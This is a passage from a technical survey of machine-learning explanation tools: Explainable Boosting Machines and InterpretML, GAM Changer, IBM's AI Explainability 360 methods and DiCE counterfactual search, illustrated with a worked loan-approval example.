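| Low income, heavy debt | −0.0625 | −0.0875 | 0.2625 | +0.0375 | 0.30 |

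The curves alone are off by almost four points on every score, and the pair term accounts for the difference. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, proposed adding pairs because people could read standard additive models, but those models were much less accurate than models with interactions. Pairs are a natural place to stop because a heat map can show two features at once but not three.

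### How training works

The software sorts each feature's values into up to 1,024 bins, so each curve is a series of flat steps. It then fits the heights of the steps by boosting, which means it trains a tiny decision tree to predict the remaining errors, adds a small fraction of that tree to the model, and repeats this thousands of times. XGBoost and other boosted-tree models work similarly, but their trees can mix several features. Each tree for an EBM's curves uses only one feature, so all the income trees add up to a single income curve.

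In the original design, boosting cycles through the features, and its steps are so small that the features' order hardly matters. Training stops when predictions for a held-out 15% of the data no longer improve.

After fitting the single-feature curves, the software uses an algorithm called FAST to look for pairs of features that interact. For each pair, FAST splits each feature at one point, dividing the cases into four blocks, and measures how much of the remaining error the blocks' averages would remove. In the loan example, each block holds one of the four borrowers, so the averages remove all of the remaining error. The software ranks the pairs by this measure, keeps the best ones and fits them to the remaining errors by boosting. Users can also choose the pairs themselves.

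The division between curves and pair terms is partly a convention. For example, raising the income curve by 0.01 at middle income and lowering the pair term by 0.01 for both middle-income borrowers would not change any prediction. InterpretML has a "purification" function that moves whatever one feature can account for into that feature's own curve, as in the table above.

The software trains 14 versions of the model on random subsets of the data, averages them, and uses the spread among them to set the error bars on each curve. In InterpretML's example, which models income from census data, the bars on the age curve widen after 70 because the data include few people that old. These bars are rough estimates, not formal tests. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) modifies the boosting algorithms to make statistical inference more rigorous.

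### One set of curves for both kinds of explanation

A global explanation of an EBM shows all its curves and heat maps and ranks them by the average size of their contributions. A local explanation lists one person's values from the same curves and heat maps. For the applicant, the explanation starts at 0.4125, adds 0.0625 for income, subtracts 0.0875 for debt and subtracts 0.0375 for the combination, which gives exactly 0.35. The calculation requires no random copies or surrogate model, so two analysts with the same EBM get the same numbers.

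With these four borrowers as background data, SHAP would assign about +0.044 to income and −0.106 to debt. It splits the pair term equally between the two features, as Shapley values do with every interaction. The EBM's longer list shows the pair term separately, as do SHAP's interaction values for tree models.

The applicant can also use the EBM to see how a change would affect the score. Moving to average debt adds 0.175 from the debt curve and 0.075 from the pair term, raising the score to 0.60. The applicant has to read both plots to get this figure, because the debt curve alone would suggest 0.525.

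Reading the model directly gets harder as feature pairs are added. InterpretML's *Hyperparameters* lists defaults of three pairs per feature for classification and five for regression. At the classification default, a credit model with 23 features would have 23 curves and 69 heat maps, so each applicant's explanation would contain 92 numbers. The documentation advises users to choose the number of pairs for readability. It reports that regression accuracy is best at about 25 to 50 pairs per feature, but that this is too many for most people to interpret.

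### Accuracy compared with other models

Nori and colleagues compared EBMs with random forests and boosted trees on five datasets and found similar accuracy. They used every method's default settings, which makes the comparison weak. On a fraud dataset, for example, the boosted-tree library LightGBM scored 0.685 and XGBoost 0.981, a gap probably due more to poor settings than to the algorithm.

In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2021), Chang, Tan and colleagues tuned each method on ten datasets from medicine, finance, retail and criminal justice. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. EBMs and XGBoost both averaged 86.6%, random forests 85.5% and logistic regression 85.3%. The EBMs had no pair terms, so the full version might have done better. EBMs trailed most clearly on a set of intensive-care records, where they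 reached 83.4% and random forests 86.0%.

Benchmarks still sometimes test EBMs without pairwise interactions. *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression* (2026) covers 55 datasets but switches off these interactions to save computing time, and warns that this may understate the EBMs' performance.

How well additive models compare with neural networks depends on the data. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, review work in which additive models limited to single features and pairs of features match the best methods on many tabular datasets. They describe the gap for images and text as extremely large, and they demonstrate it by classifying birds in photographs. A lender using tabular data would therefore lose little or no accuracy by choosing a readable model, but a developer of image software would lose a great deal.

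### Correlated features and conflicting curves

Additive models with similar accuracy can have very different curves. Chang and colleagues trained several on COMPAS, a dataset of defendants in Florida that researchers use to study racial bias in predictions of reoffending. One model showed a strong effect of race and another showed none.

Correlated features can make a model's explanations depend on how it was trained. If race and other features carry overlapping information, a model can assign an effect to any of them with little change in its predictions. Training that rotates through the features tends to spread the effect among them, while training that always picks the most useful feature next tends to concentrate it in one. If a bank recorded monthly repayments as well as debt, the first method would give each a share of the effect, but the second might give it all to debt. An applicant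 would see two moderate reasons for refusal with the first method and a single large one with the second.

On COMPAS, the best-first version of the EBM showed little or no effect of race or sex. Its overall error was only 0.5% higher than the rotating version's, but its error for Asian defendants was 6.5% higher. There were only 31 Asian defendants, and the 11 Native American defendants got better predictions from the best-first version, so the group figures are unreliable. The stronger concern is that an auditor checking for bias may see a flat curve for race and conclude that race doesn't matter, when the model has picked up the same information from other features.

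This affects current users because InterpretML no longer relies mainly on rotation. Version 0.5.1, from February 2024, made best-first steps part of the default, and the current setting takes ten of them for every rotating step. InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* warns that the change can alter the curves. Chang and colleagues tested a purely best-first method, so their results may not fully apply to this mixture. An auditor can restore the rotation by setting `greedy_ratio` to zero and compare the curves.

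Some surprising shapes in the curves reflect real patterns in the data. In the intensive-care records, the EBM's predicted risk of death dipped near blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues think doctors treat patients more aggressively above those thresholds, which lowers their risk. But the EBM also produced sudden jumps when the researchers trained it on artificial data generated from a smooth curve. So although the curves show exactly what the model computes, they are much less certain to describe the patients accurately.

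### Releases in 2025 and 2026

Several more defaults changed in 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of interpret*. Version 0.6.9, in January, added new ways to handle missing values, which can change a curve's shape. Version 0.6.10, in March, changed the default size of the trees for classification, and version 0.6.12, in June, raised the default number of pairs. Retraining on the same data after an upgrade could produce different curves and a longer explanation, so a bank that must reproduce its decisions should record the version and settings.

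Later releases focused more on speed and compatibility. Version 0.7.0, released in July 2025, changed the format of one training input. NewReleases' *github interpretml/interpret v0.7.7* (2026) lists faster predictions, especially for single cases, and a fix for a bug where negative zero could create an unpredictable category. Version 0.7.8 followed on 17 March 2026 and was still the newest in the piwheels *interpret-core* listing that May.

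### The case against explaining a model afterwards

Rich Caruana, a Microsoft researcher who worked on most of these methods, called a 2022 talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models*. That advice is strongest where mistakes have serious consequences and the data fit in a table. Greenwell points out in *Fitting Explainable Boosting Machines in R with the ebm Package* that post-hoc explanations are usually approximate and rest on strong assumptions. An EBM's explanations are exact, so if it is also as accurate as a black-box model, a hospital or bank gains little from using a model it can't read.

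The usual example is a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It had learned that asthma lowers the risk, probably because patients with asthma got earlier and more intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide admissions might send those patients home. Testing accuracy on past patients would not expose the problem, because the pattern is real in the records, but a doctor can see it in the EBM's asthma term. A SHAP plot of a less readable model might reveal it too, but with an EBM the doctor can also find and remove every term that includes asthma.

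However, many people can't choose their model. Caruana (2020) recommends post-hoc methods for anyone who lacks the training data, receives a finished model, must use a particular type of model or wants to understand a complex pipeline from end to end. That covers the many financial firms that rent their AI from suppliers. It also covers most work with images and text. InterpretML's FAQ lists both as unsupported, and a curve for the brightness of one pixel would mean little.

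As a compromise, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) train an additive model to imitate the existing one. The additive model shows the original's overall behaviour as a set of curves, but it is still a surrogate.

Enouen and Liu test SHAP by checking how well an additive model can imitate a complex one. If the additive model can match the complex model's accuracy or reproduce its predictions, they argue, SHAP's explanations are generally trustworthy on that dataset. If it can't, the complex model probably depends on interactions that SHAP's single scores don't show. This implies that SHAP is most reliable where a developer could have used an additive model instead. Post-hoc methods are still necessary in the other cases, but their output needs the most checking there.

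### GAM Changer

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a free browser tool that exchanges models with InterpretML. It lets users change the model itself, whereas most settings in an explanation toolkit change only what the user sees. A doctor or loan officer can select part of a curve and drag, smooth or level it, delete its effect, or force it to rise or fall steadily. The explanation stays exact because the model uses the edited curve to make its predictions.

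In one session, a physician on the team reviewed a model that predicted which children needed treatment for sepsis. Its risk curve dipped between 103 and 104°F, possibly because doctors had waited to see whether fever medicine worked. The physician flattened the dip so that the model would not underestimate these children's risk.

The team also edited the pneumonia model, removing the effect of asthma and a sudden drop in risk after age 100. The age edit lowered overall accuracy by only 0.0004, but it affected 28 patients in the sample and gave two of them false alarms. The tool also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women. It calculates accuracy for selected patients or a chosen group as well as for everyone, because overall accuracy can hide an edit's harm to a small group. It records every edit, lets users undo edits and requires them to confirm each one before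 saving.

Those checks matter because edits can have unexpected results. Suppose someone thinks the bank penalises debt too harshly and deletes both the debt curve and the pair term from the four-borrower model. The applicant's score rises from 0.35 to 0.475, but the applicant is still refused. The score of the middle-income borrower with average debt falls from 0.60 to 0.475, and that borrower loses the loan. Deleting only the debt curve would leave debt in the pair term. InterpretML's function for making a curve rise or fall steadily also leaves the pair terms unchanged.

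Wang and colleagues tested the tool with seven data scientists, four of them from finance, in sessions of about an hour. The participants edited a model that predicted whether borrowers would repay their loans. On a seven-point scale, they gave the tool average ratings of 6.14 for ease of use, 5.86 for ease of understanding and 7.00 for enjoyment. They were volunteers from InterpretML's online issue board who already used additive models at work, so the ratings are weak evidence of how loan officers or doctors would rate the tool. The researchers also did not measure whether the edits improved the model.

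The interviews are more informative than the ratings. All seven interviewees had seen models with patterns that made no sense to them, and most already fixed such patterns by dropping features or retraining. Two had to fix them because American lenders must give refused applicants reasons, and an odd curve in the model produces a reason that makes no sense. One of them wanted a model that was "easier to explain in adverse action calls", in which applicants ask why the lender refused them.

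The participants disagreed about what to fix. In the loan model, the predicted chance of repayment rose as debt went from 0% to 3% of income, levelled off, and fell after 8%. Five participants found the initial rise plausible, because people with no debt may have little experience of borrowing. Two of the five raised the scores for low debt anyway, and one said, "We do not want a model to punish people with no debt." Another kept the rise and smoothed out its bumps, while a fourth would not raise the scores without asking a finance expert.

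One participant thought retraining a model was more objective than editing it by hand. Another worried that anyone with access could add whatever relationship they liked. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards cannot stop a user from introducing bias or deliberately manipulating predictions, and call for guidelines and research on how to audit edited models.

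## AI Explainability 360 and explanations chosen by type of user

InterpretML mostly serves people who build or edit models, while AI Explainability 360 has a wider audience. Arya and colleagues argued that because its readers differ so much, a toolkit should contain many kinds of explanation and help people choose among them. IBM released the library in August 2019 with eight methods, a glossary, five tutorials and a web demonstration that opens with a choice of user: data scientist, loan officer or bank customer. It is still the clearest attempt to plan an explanation toolkit around the people who read its output.

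### A decision tree for choosing a method

The main guide to the methods is a small decision tree. It first separates static from interactive explanations, then explanations of a dataset from explanations of a model. Explanations of a model are divided into local and global, and then by whether they use a post-hoc method or a model that doesn't need one. The last branches determine the form of the output, such as features or example cases.

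Arya and colleagues use the tree to choose explanations for three people at a bank. The bank has a complicated approval process that it wants to keep, so all three need post-hoc explanations.

| Person | What they want to know | Path after "static" and "model" | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | Is this recommendation justified? | Local, post-hoc, samples | ProtoDash |
| Refused applicant | What could I change to get approval? | Local, post-hoc, features | Contrastive Explanations Method |
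| Bank executive | Does the model generally rely on sensible factors? | Global, post-hoc, surrogate | ProfWeight |

ProfWeight, the executive's method, is the weakest match. It uses an accurate neural network to weight each training example, then retrains a simple model, such as a short decision tree, on the weighted examples. This tends to make the simple model more accurate, but the executive wants to know how the existing model behaves, and the retrained tree may behave differently. Arya and colleagues mention training a rule learner on the existing model's predictions, which seems preferable here.

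The questions in the tree are all about the explanation rather than its reader. They use terms that few applicants would recognise, and the three roles appear only in the worked examples. Arya and colleagues acknowledge this when they say a data scientist would usually make the choices with the reader's needs in mind.

Three leaves of the tree had only a question mark at release because the toolkit had no method for them. One was for describing how a dataset is distributed. Another was for visualising a whole model, the category that includes partial dependence plots. The third was the entire interactive branch, since the toolkit, in its makers' words, "focuses on static explanations". They invited others to contribute the missing methods.

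### Code that follows the modelling pipeline

A programmer who opens the library finds no section for loan officers or applicants. The code groups methods by the stage of a project at which a data scientist would use them:

- *Data explainers* work on a dataset before anyone trains a model. ProtoDash belongs here.
- *Directly interpretable explainers* train a readable model from labelled data. The rule learners belong here, and so does TED.
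- *Local post-hoc explainers* explain single predictions of a finished model. This group has separate base classes for methods that only query the model and methods that need its internals.
- *Global post-hoc explainers*, such as ProfWeight, explain a finished model as a whole.

The code groups some methods differently from the tree. The loan officer reaches ProtoDash through "local" and "post-hoc", but the code classes it as a data explainer because it selects records and can do so without any model. The code's grouping suits developers. Every method in a group has the same basic commands, so a developer can swap one for another or add a new one by extending the group's base class. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2020) report in *AI Explainability 360* that they added LIME and SHAP this way in the second release, which brought the total to ten methods.

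### ProtoDash and the loan officer

ProtoDash chooses prototypes, either for a whole dataset or for a single case. *Efficient Data Representation by Selecting Prototypes with Importance Weights* (2017) describes the algorithm. Let $\mu_j$ be the similarity of candidate $j$ to the case (or its average similarity to a dataset), let $K$ hold the similarities between candidates, and let $w$ hold the weight of each chosen prototype. The gradient that the algorithm follows, $\mu - Kw$, corresponds to maximising

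$$l(w) = \mu^\top w - \tfrac12\, w^\top K w, \qquad w \ge 0.$$

The first term rewards prototypes that resemble the case, and the second penalises prototypes that resemble each other. ProtoDash starts with the candidate most similar to the case, finds its best weight, and adds the candidate with the largest remaining gradient. It refits all the weights after each addition and stops at a set number of prototypes or when the improvement becomes too small. A slower version, ProtoGreedy, tries every remaining candidate at each step instead of using the gradient.

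Suppose the bank has three past borrowers who might serve as prototypes for the applicant:

| Past borrower | Similarity to applicant | Similarity to A | Gradient after choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.84 | 0.99 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.67 | 0.38 | +0.34 |

ProtoDash chooses A first, with a weight of 0.88. It then chooses C over B, although B is much closer to the applicant, because B is almost a copy of A. After refitting, A has a weight of 0.73 and C has 0.39. A loan officer could misread the prototypes as simply the past customers nearest to the applicant.

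The toolkit adds a score for each feature, to show where a prototype resembles the case. If the case has the value $x_j$, the prototype has $x'_j$ and the feature's standard deviation is $\sigma_j$, the score is

$$\theta_j = \exp\!\left(-\frac{|x_j - x'_j|}{\sigma_j}\right).$$

If the applicant's debt repayments take up 40% of income, a past borrower's took up 45%, and the standard deviation is 10 points, the gap is 5 points and the score is $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$. A gap of 20 points would score 0.14, and a perfect match scores 1. Arya and colleagues call this score "feature importance", which can be misread because the formula doesn't include the model. A feature that the bank's model doesn't use still scores 1 whenever the two people match on it.

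The web demonstration shows how much presentation matters. In it, three defaulters lead a loan officer to hold off on lending to a customer called Robert, but one of them is much more like him than the other two. Their similarity scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, are 0.690, 0.114 and 0.108. The third defaulter was using 85% of his available revolving credit, against 21% for Robert. Robert's external risk estimate, a figure much like a credit score, was higher than that of any of the three defaulters.

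The unanimous outcomes are also weaker evidence than they look because, according to the demonstration's text, ProtoDash compares the customer with people whose repayment records matched the model's prediction. If the model predicts default, the officer sees only defaulters and not a customer just like Robert who repaid in full, which is the case the officer most needs to see when checking the recommendation. A developer could fix this by drawing prototypes from both outcomes and showing them side by side.

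### The Contrastive Explanations Method and the applicant

A doctor might diagnose an illness because a patient has a fever but lacks another symptom. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) presents the Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM), designed to give both kinds of reason for a model's prediction. The *pertinent positive* is the minimum that must be present for the model to make the same prediction, and the *pertinent negative* is the minimum that must stay absent because adding it would change the prediction. In a picture of a handwritten 3, the pertinent positive could be a few key strokes, and the pertinent negative could be the blank space where extra strokes would make an 8.

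For a table of numbers, the toolkit has to define "present" and "absent". Arya and colleagues define a pertinent positive as the smallest values, none larger than the case's own, that keep the prediction the same. A pertinent negative is the smallest set of additions or increases that changes the prediction. These definitions work well for ink on a page, where zero means blank, but less well for income, because a low income is not the absence of anything.

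The loan table illustrates the difficulty if income and debt are coded so that larger numbers mean more of each. The applicant's pertinent positive is then low income with average debt, the smallest scored combination that the bank refuses, with a score of 0.40. The applicant could take this to mean that average debt is enough for a refusal, but with their actual middle income, average debt would bring approval. There is no pertinent negative, because more income never raises a heavily indebted borrower's score above the cut-off and more debt doesn't help.

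If debt is replaced with spare borrowing capacity, which rises as debt falls, the pertinent negative becomes a one-step increase in capacity. That increase brings the score to 0.60 and is the advice the applicant needs. The model makes the same decisions in both versions. A developer who uses CEM on financial data therefore has to decide which direction counts as "more" for every feature, and the applicant won't know the developer made that choice.

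The toolkit also scores features for CEM, using one minus an exponential. For a pertinent negative, a change of 5 in a feature with a standard deviation of 10 scores $1 - e^{-0.5} \approx 0.39$, and a larger change scores higher. A high score marks a difference in CEM but a similarity in ProtoDash, which could easily confuse bank staff who see both.

Dhurandhar and colleagues tested CEM on handwritten digits, procurement fraud and brain activity, and reported that experts found its explanations easy to understand and evaluate. The most concrete evidence from practice comes from a later review of the toolkit's use, *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2022). A large company had a model that sorted IT complaints into a few hundred categories with nearly 95% accuracy, but staff distrusted it because nobody could explain its mistakes. Experts judged about 80% of CEM's explanations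 of those mistakes reasonable, compared with 40% for an earlier method similar to LIME. An explanation can sound reasonable without accurately describing how the model reached its result, so this is better evidence of the explanations' acceptability than of their accuracy.

CEM requires access to the model's internals, so a bank that can only submit queries can't use it. A related method introduced in 2023, the nearest-neighbour contrastive explainer, works with query access. It searches a set of real examples for the one closest to the applicant that received a different prediction, so the applicant sees a real person's case.

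### Learning a rule short enough to remember

The toolkit's main rule learner is Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation (BRCG). It produces a model of the form "approve if (this and this) or (that and that)", where each bracketed group is a clause. The algorithm looks for the set of clauses that makes the fewest errors, with a penalty for length.

Let $P$ be the past cases that should get a yes and $Z$ those that should get a no, out of $n$ in total. Let $w_k$ be 1 if the rule includes clause $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $K_i$ be the clauses that case $i$ satisfies. The toolkit's version minimises

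$$\frac1n\sum_{i\in P}\xi_i \;+\; \frac1n\sum_{i\in Z}\sum_{k\in K_i} w_k \;+\; \sum_k c_k w_k, \qquad \text{with } \xi_i + \sum_{k\in K_i} w_k \ge 1 \text{ and } \xi_i \ge 0 \text{ for } i \in P.$$

The first term counts wrongful refusals, because $\xi_i$ must be 1 when no clause covers a case that should be approved. The second counts wrongful approvals. The complexity $c_k$ of a clause is a fixed amount $\lambda_0$ plus $\lambda_1$ for each condition in it.

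If the seven scored cells of the loan table represent seven equally common borrowers, the one-condition rule "approve unless debt is heavy" gets one of them wrong and has a total penalty of $\lambda_0 + \lambda_1 + \tfrac17$. Also requiring that income is not low removes the mistake and makes the penalty $\lambda_0 + 2\lambda_1$. The longer rule has the lower penalty if $\lambda_1$ is below one seventh, or about 0.14. So whoever sets $\lambda_1$ decides how much accuracy to give up for a shorter rule.

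Real data have too many possible clauses to list, because a clause can require a yes, require a no or ignore each feature. Column generation gets around this in four steps:

1. Solve an easier version of the problem, in which clauses can be partly included, using only a small set of clauses.
2. Search for a clause outside the set that would lower the total cost, and add it.
3. Repeat until the search finds nothing useful.
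4. Choose the final rule from the clauses in the set.

The original algorithm relied on an integer-programming solver such as CPLEX, which many users would have to pay for. Arya and colleagues replaced it with a beam search, which builds clauses one condition at a time and keeps only the most promising few (five by default), so it can miss the best clause. On 15 datasets, this "light" version balanced accuracy and simplicity less well on average than the original, but better than the earlier rule learners in the comparison.

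In *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions*, Hind, Wei and Zhang (2020) ran the light version on credit records for about 10,000 people and rounded the thresholds in the resulting rule. The rule approves anyone who meets four conditions: card and other revolving debt of at most 60% of the limit, more than 85% of credit agreements never delinquent, accounts more than four years old on average, and no delinquency in the past year. It also approves anyone with revolving debt of at most 40% of the limit and no credit inquiries for two years. It predicts repayment with 71% accuracy. A refused customer could check the rule against a bank statement and a credit report.

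IBM's team entered a similar rule set, with two clauses of three conditions each, in a contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO. It was 72% accurate, while the best models reached about 74%. The judges showed data scientists each entry's explanations and asked them to predict the model's output. Correct predictions counted for 70% of the score and speed for 30%. IBM's entry won that evaluation, though FICO did not publish the scores. A short rule has an obvious advantage here because the explanation is the whole model. Still, lenders will often be better off giving up two points of accuracy for a model that people can work out in their heads.

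### TED and explanations written for an audience

TED (Teaching Explanations for Decisions) comes closest to making explanations for a particular reader. Hind, Wei and colleagues (2018) compare it to training a new loan officer. A supervisor goes through old applications and gives the right decision for each, along with a reason such as "insufficient salary" or "too much existing debt". In time the trainee can give both decisions and reasons for new applications.

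The standard version of TED adds an explanation to each training example, alongside the usual features and decision. The software merges the decision and explanation into a single label. The applicant's label would be "refused: too much existing debt", while the low-income borrower with average debt might have "refused: insufficient salary". Any ordinary classifier can learn these labels. When it predicts one for a new case, the software splits the label back into a decision and an explanation.

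Because people write TED's explanations, the explanations can use the audience's vocabulary and ideas that aren't features of the model. TED never produces a new reason, so a bank can list every reason it might give, and an auditor could read the list before the first customer applies.

TED's explanations may be unfaithful, because it learns which reason an expert would probably give, and that reason need not match the pattern behind the decision. A classifier that relied on postcodes could still return "insufficient salary" if that is what the experts wrote for similar people. Hind and colleagues measure an explanation's accuracy by comparing it with the expert's, so their tests would not detect the mismatch. TED also cannot explain the model a bank already has, so the bank must train a new one to use TED.

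TED also needs data that hardly anyone collects. To demonstrate it, Arya and colleagues wanted records of employees who might leave a company, with a personnel specialist's reason for flagging each one. No such dataset existed, so they invented one. They chose eight features, including salary competitiveness, performance rating and time in the job, which allow more than 80 million combinations. They then wrote 25 rules for common situations, such as a long wait for promotion, generated 10,000 random employees and applied the rules. The number of the rule that matches an employee serves as the explanation.

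This shows how the data should look, but it skips the work that TED would require in practice. At one minute per explanation, 10,000 records would take a specialist about 167 hours. If a company's experts could put their reasoning into 25 rules, the company could apply those rules directly instead of training a model to learn them.

Hind and colleagues later reduced the work by training a model on the records that have explanations, using it to fill in the missing ones, and then running TED on everything. This cut the explanations required by 90% with little loss of accuracy, which would bring the specialist's time down to about 17 hours. Accuracy also held up with more than 30 possible explanations and declined gradually as the researchers made the explanations less consistent. But these experiments again used explanations generated by rules, with artificial noise to imitate human disagreement,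 and real experts may be inconsistent in ways that are harder to learn.

People who are already making the decisions can write down their reasons with little extra effort, and Hind and colleagues cite several studies in which doing so added almost no time. Reasons are much harder to give when the labels come from events. A bank knows which borrowers defaulted, but no loan officer can say with confidence why a particular one did. In *Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions Using Embeddings and Multi-Task Learning*, Codella, Hind and colleagues (2019) extended TED to predicting chemical odours and skin cancer. The explanations in those tests were also synthetic, and training on them sometimes made the predictions more accurate.

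### How far the explanations adapt to people

In AI Explainability 360, a developer chooses an explanation method for each type of user in advance. Every refused loan applicant then gets the output of the Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM) in the same form, regardless of their financial knowledge or what they want to do with the explanation. An applicant who finds it unhelpful can't adjust it or ask for another kind.

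TED allows somewhat more tailoring. For the employee data, Hind and colleagues wrote explanations at three levels of detail, from eight broad reasons such as "Promotion Lag" to finer versions that depend on the employee's part of the company. A manager could get the least detailed explanations and a specialist the most detailed. But someone must still write each set in advance and decide who gets which. In their 2019 comparison of toolkits, Arya and colleagues called TED's output "persona-specific". The 2020 article used the heading "self-explaining" instead, which is more accurate.

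Arya and colleagues also based their matching of methods to roles on plausible reasoning and a demonstration. They did not test whether loan officers make better decisions with prototypes, or whether applicants understand a pertinent negative. Sorting people by role is still an improvement on giving everyone a bar chart of SHAP values, because it makes developers think about what each reader is trying to do. It is best seen as advice to developers about their audience.

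### Use since 2019 and condition in 2026

The toolkit's makers published an account of its uptake after two years. One large financial institution used it to train a new data science team, which tried to answer four questions about its models: which features matter overall, which drove a given decision, what small change would reverse it, and whether similar inputs get the same result. The toolkit had a method for each question, though Arya and colleagues say the toolkit itself had inspired some of them. A group at a major financial regulator asked for help understanding explanation methods before updating its rules.

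In the most striking case, at a chip manufacturer, ProfWeight raised the performance of a small decision tree for predicting chip quality by about 13%. Engineers then tightened their control of some of the factors that the tree identified, and the number of wafers within specification rose by 1.3%. There was no comparison group, so other changes at the plant could have contributed. In all these cases, the people who used the explanations were data scientists, engineers, IT experts and regulatory staff. No case describes a refused borrower, or anyone else about whom a decision was made, getting an explanation from the toolkit.

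The package had 26,218 downloads by September 2021. IBM had already given the project to a branch of the Linux Foundation, as LF AI Foundation's *3 Trusted AI Toolkits Join LF AI as Newest Incubation Projects* (2020) announced. Arya and colleagues expected a December 2021 release with four new methods based on counterfactuals and influence functions, but Trusted-AI's *Releases* lists no such version. The next release was 0.3.0, which DepScope's *aix360* dates to 31 July 2023. The notes for 0.3.0 mention none of the four methods.

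Version 0.3.0 also added three methods that explain forecasts from time series, such as sensor readings or sales figures. One adapts LIME, another adapts ICE curves, and the third uses integrated gradients. The ICE version changes a whole stretch of readings together, because changing one day's reading while holding its neighbours fixed would create an unrealistic series. Another addition finds rules for the cases in which two models disagree, which would suit a bank replacing an old scoring system. A tool for comparing sentences produces several alternative explanations, so users have some choice if the first seems poor.

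Installation has become the toolkit's most practical problem. PyPI's *AI Explainability 360 v0.3.0* lists Python 3.10 for ProtoDash, BRCG and TED, but Python 3.6 for CEM, ProfWeight and SHAP. According to the same page, methods with different requirements may not install together. A bank following the original example would need one environment for the loan officer's explanations and another for the applicant's and the executive's. The second would run on Python 3.6, which lost official support in 2021.

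Work on the project has slowed but not stopped. In 2024 developers added Ecertify, which estimates how far from a case its explanation still holds. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / Trusted-AI/AIX360 issues and pull requests* shows that a missing-module error with 26 comments is still open, as is a request to integrate one of the four methods promised for 2021. SourcePulse's *AIX360 by Trusted-AI* lists the project as seven years old and records a commit within the previous two months, but rates its maintainers' responsiveness as "inactive". DepScope counts about 385 downloads a week and advises caution. The toolkit remains useful for its tutorials and for individual methods, but a company starting a new system in 2026 should check that the methods it needs still run.

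IBM researchers have built a separate toolkit for language models, *ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025), which explains a model's answer by the parts of the prompt that led to it. Two of its base classes are modelled on those of AI Explainability 360. One of its methods, CELL, follows CEM in looking for a small edit to the prompt that changes the answer. In their example, a model asked for the best way to get from New York to Los Angeles answers "Airline", and replacing "way" with "price" changes the answer to "$1,099". Wei and colleagues classify methods by how much access they need to the model and by the size of the pieces of text they handle, but not by type of user, such as loan officer, applicant or executive.

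## DiCE and Alibi, which search for changes that would reverse a decision

A counterfactual from AI Explainability 360 may involve a change that a refused applicant can't make. DiCE and Alibi are Python libraries that let a developer rule out such changes before the search begins. DiCE, short for Diverse Counterfactual Explanations, concentrates on counterfactuals. Alibi, from the company Seldon, covers several kinds of explanation, including counterfactuals and rules called anchors.

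### Counterfactual search as optimisation

In the loan table, anyone can find the nearest approval by eye. With 23 features a program has to search, and it needs a formula for deciding which of two candidates is better. The formula that Wachter and colleagues proposed has two parts: how far the candidate's prediction is from the desired one, and how far the candidate is from the real person. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, added a part that rewards variety. Their method, which became DiCE, looks for $k$ counterfactuals $c_1, \ldots, c_k$ at once by minimising

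$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{yloss}(f(c_i),y)\;+\;\frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(c_i,x)\;-\;\lambda_2\det(K), \qquad K_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+\text{dist}(c_i,c_j)}.$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ the person's data and $y$ the desired outcome.

The first term is a penalty for missing the desired prediction. For an approval it equals $\max(0,\,1-\ln\frac{p}{1-p})$, where $p$ is the model's score, so it is zero for any score above about 0.73. A squared error would keep penalising scores below 1, so the applicant would have to change more than approval requires.

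The second term is the average distance from the person. For a numeric feature, DiCE divides the change by the median absolute deviation, the typical gap between people's values and the median. A categorical feature such as occupation counts as 1 if it changes and 0 if it doesn't.

The third term rewards variety. The determinant of $K$ is zero when two counterfactuals are identical and rises towards 1 as they move apart. With only two counterfactuals, it is $1-K_{12}^2$.

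On the loan table, suppose that one step in income or debt counts as one typical gap. If the applicant asks for a single counterfactual, the best is average debt, which lifts the score from 0.35 to 0.60. High income alone reaches only 0.45 and so pays a large penalty for missing the cut-off. If the applicant asks for two, there are three pairs of approved cells to choose from. With the paper's weights, $\lambda_1=0.5$ and $\lambda_2=1$, the totals are:

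| Pair of counterfactuals | Prediction penalty | Distance penalty | Variety reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average debt; light debt | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Average debt; high income with light debt | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.75 | **0.12** |
| Light debt; high income with light debt | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.34 |

The middle pair scores best. It combines the one-step change with a three-step change that includes an unnecessary raise, since the applicant would be approved at their present income if their debt were light. With $\lambda_2$ at zero, the first pair would narrowly score best. DiCE has a clean-up step that moves numeric features back towards their original values as long as the prediction holds, but the paper's version only undoes small changes.

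If the model has gradients, as neural networks do, DiCE minimises the formula by gradient descent. It starts from random points and adjusts all the counterfactuals together in small steps, up to 5,000 of them. Categories can't change by small amounts, so DiCE treats each option as a number between 0 and 1, penalises sets of options that don't add up to 1, and picks the option with the largest number at the end. The formula can have many local minima, so the search may end with a poor answer or none.

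For other models, DiCE's *Generating counterfactual explanations with any ML model* demonstrates three methods that only query the model. Random search tries random values for the features. Genetic search keeps the better candidates and combines them. The third method uses an index called a k-d tree to find the nearest training cases with the desired outcome. Random search is quick. In DiCE's introductory tutorial, it found two counterfactuals for a random forest in under half a second, while gradient search took 93 seconds to find four for a neural network. But according to the DiCE reference pages, random search and the k-d tree method ignore the weights for closeness and variety, so adjusting those weights has no effect on their results.

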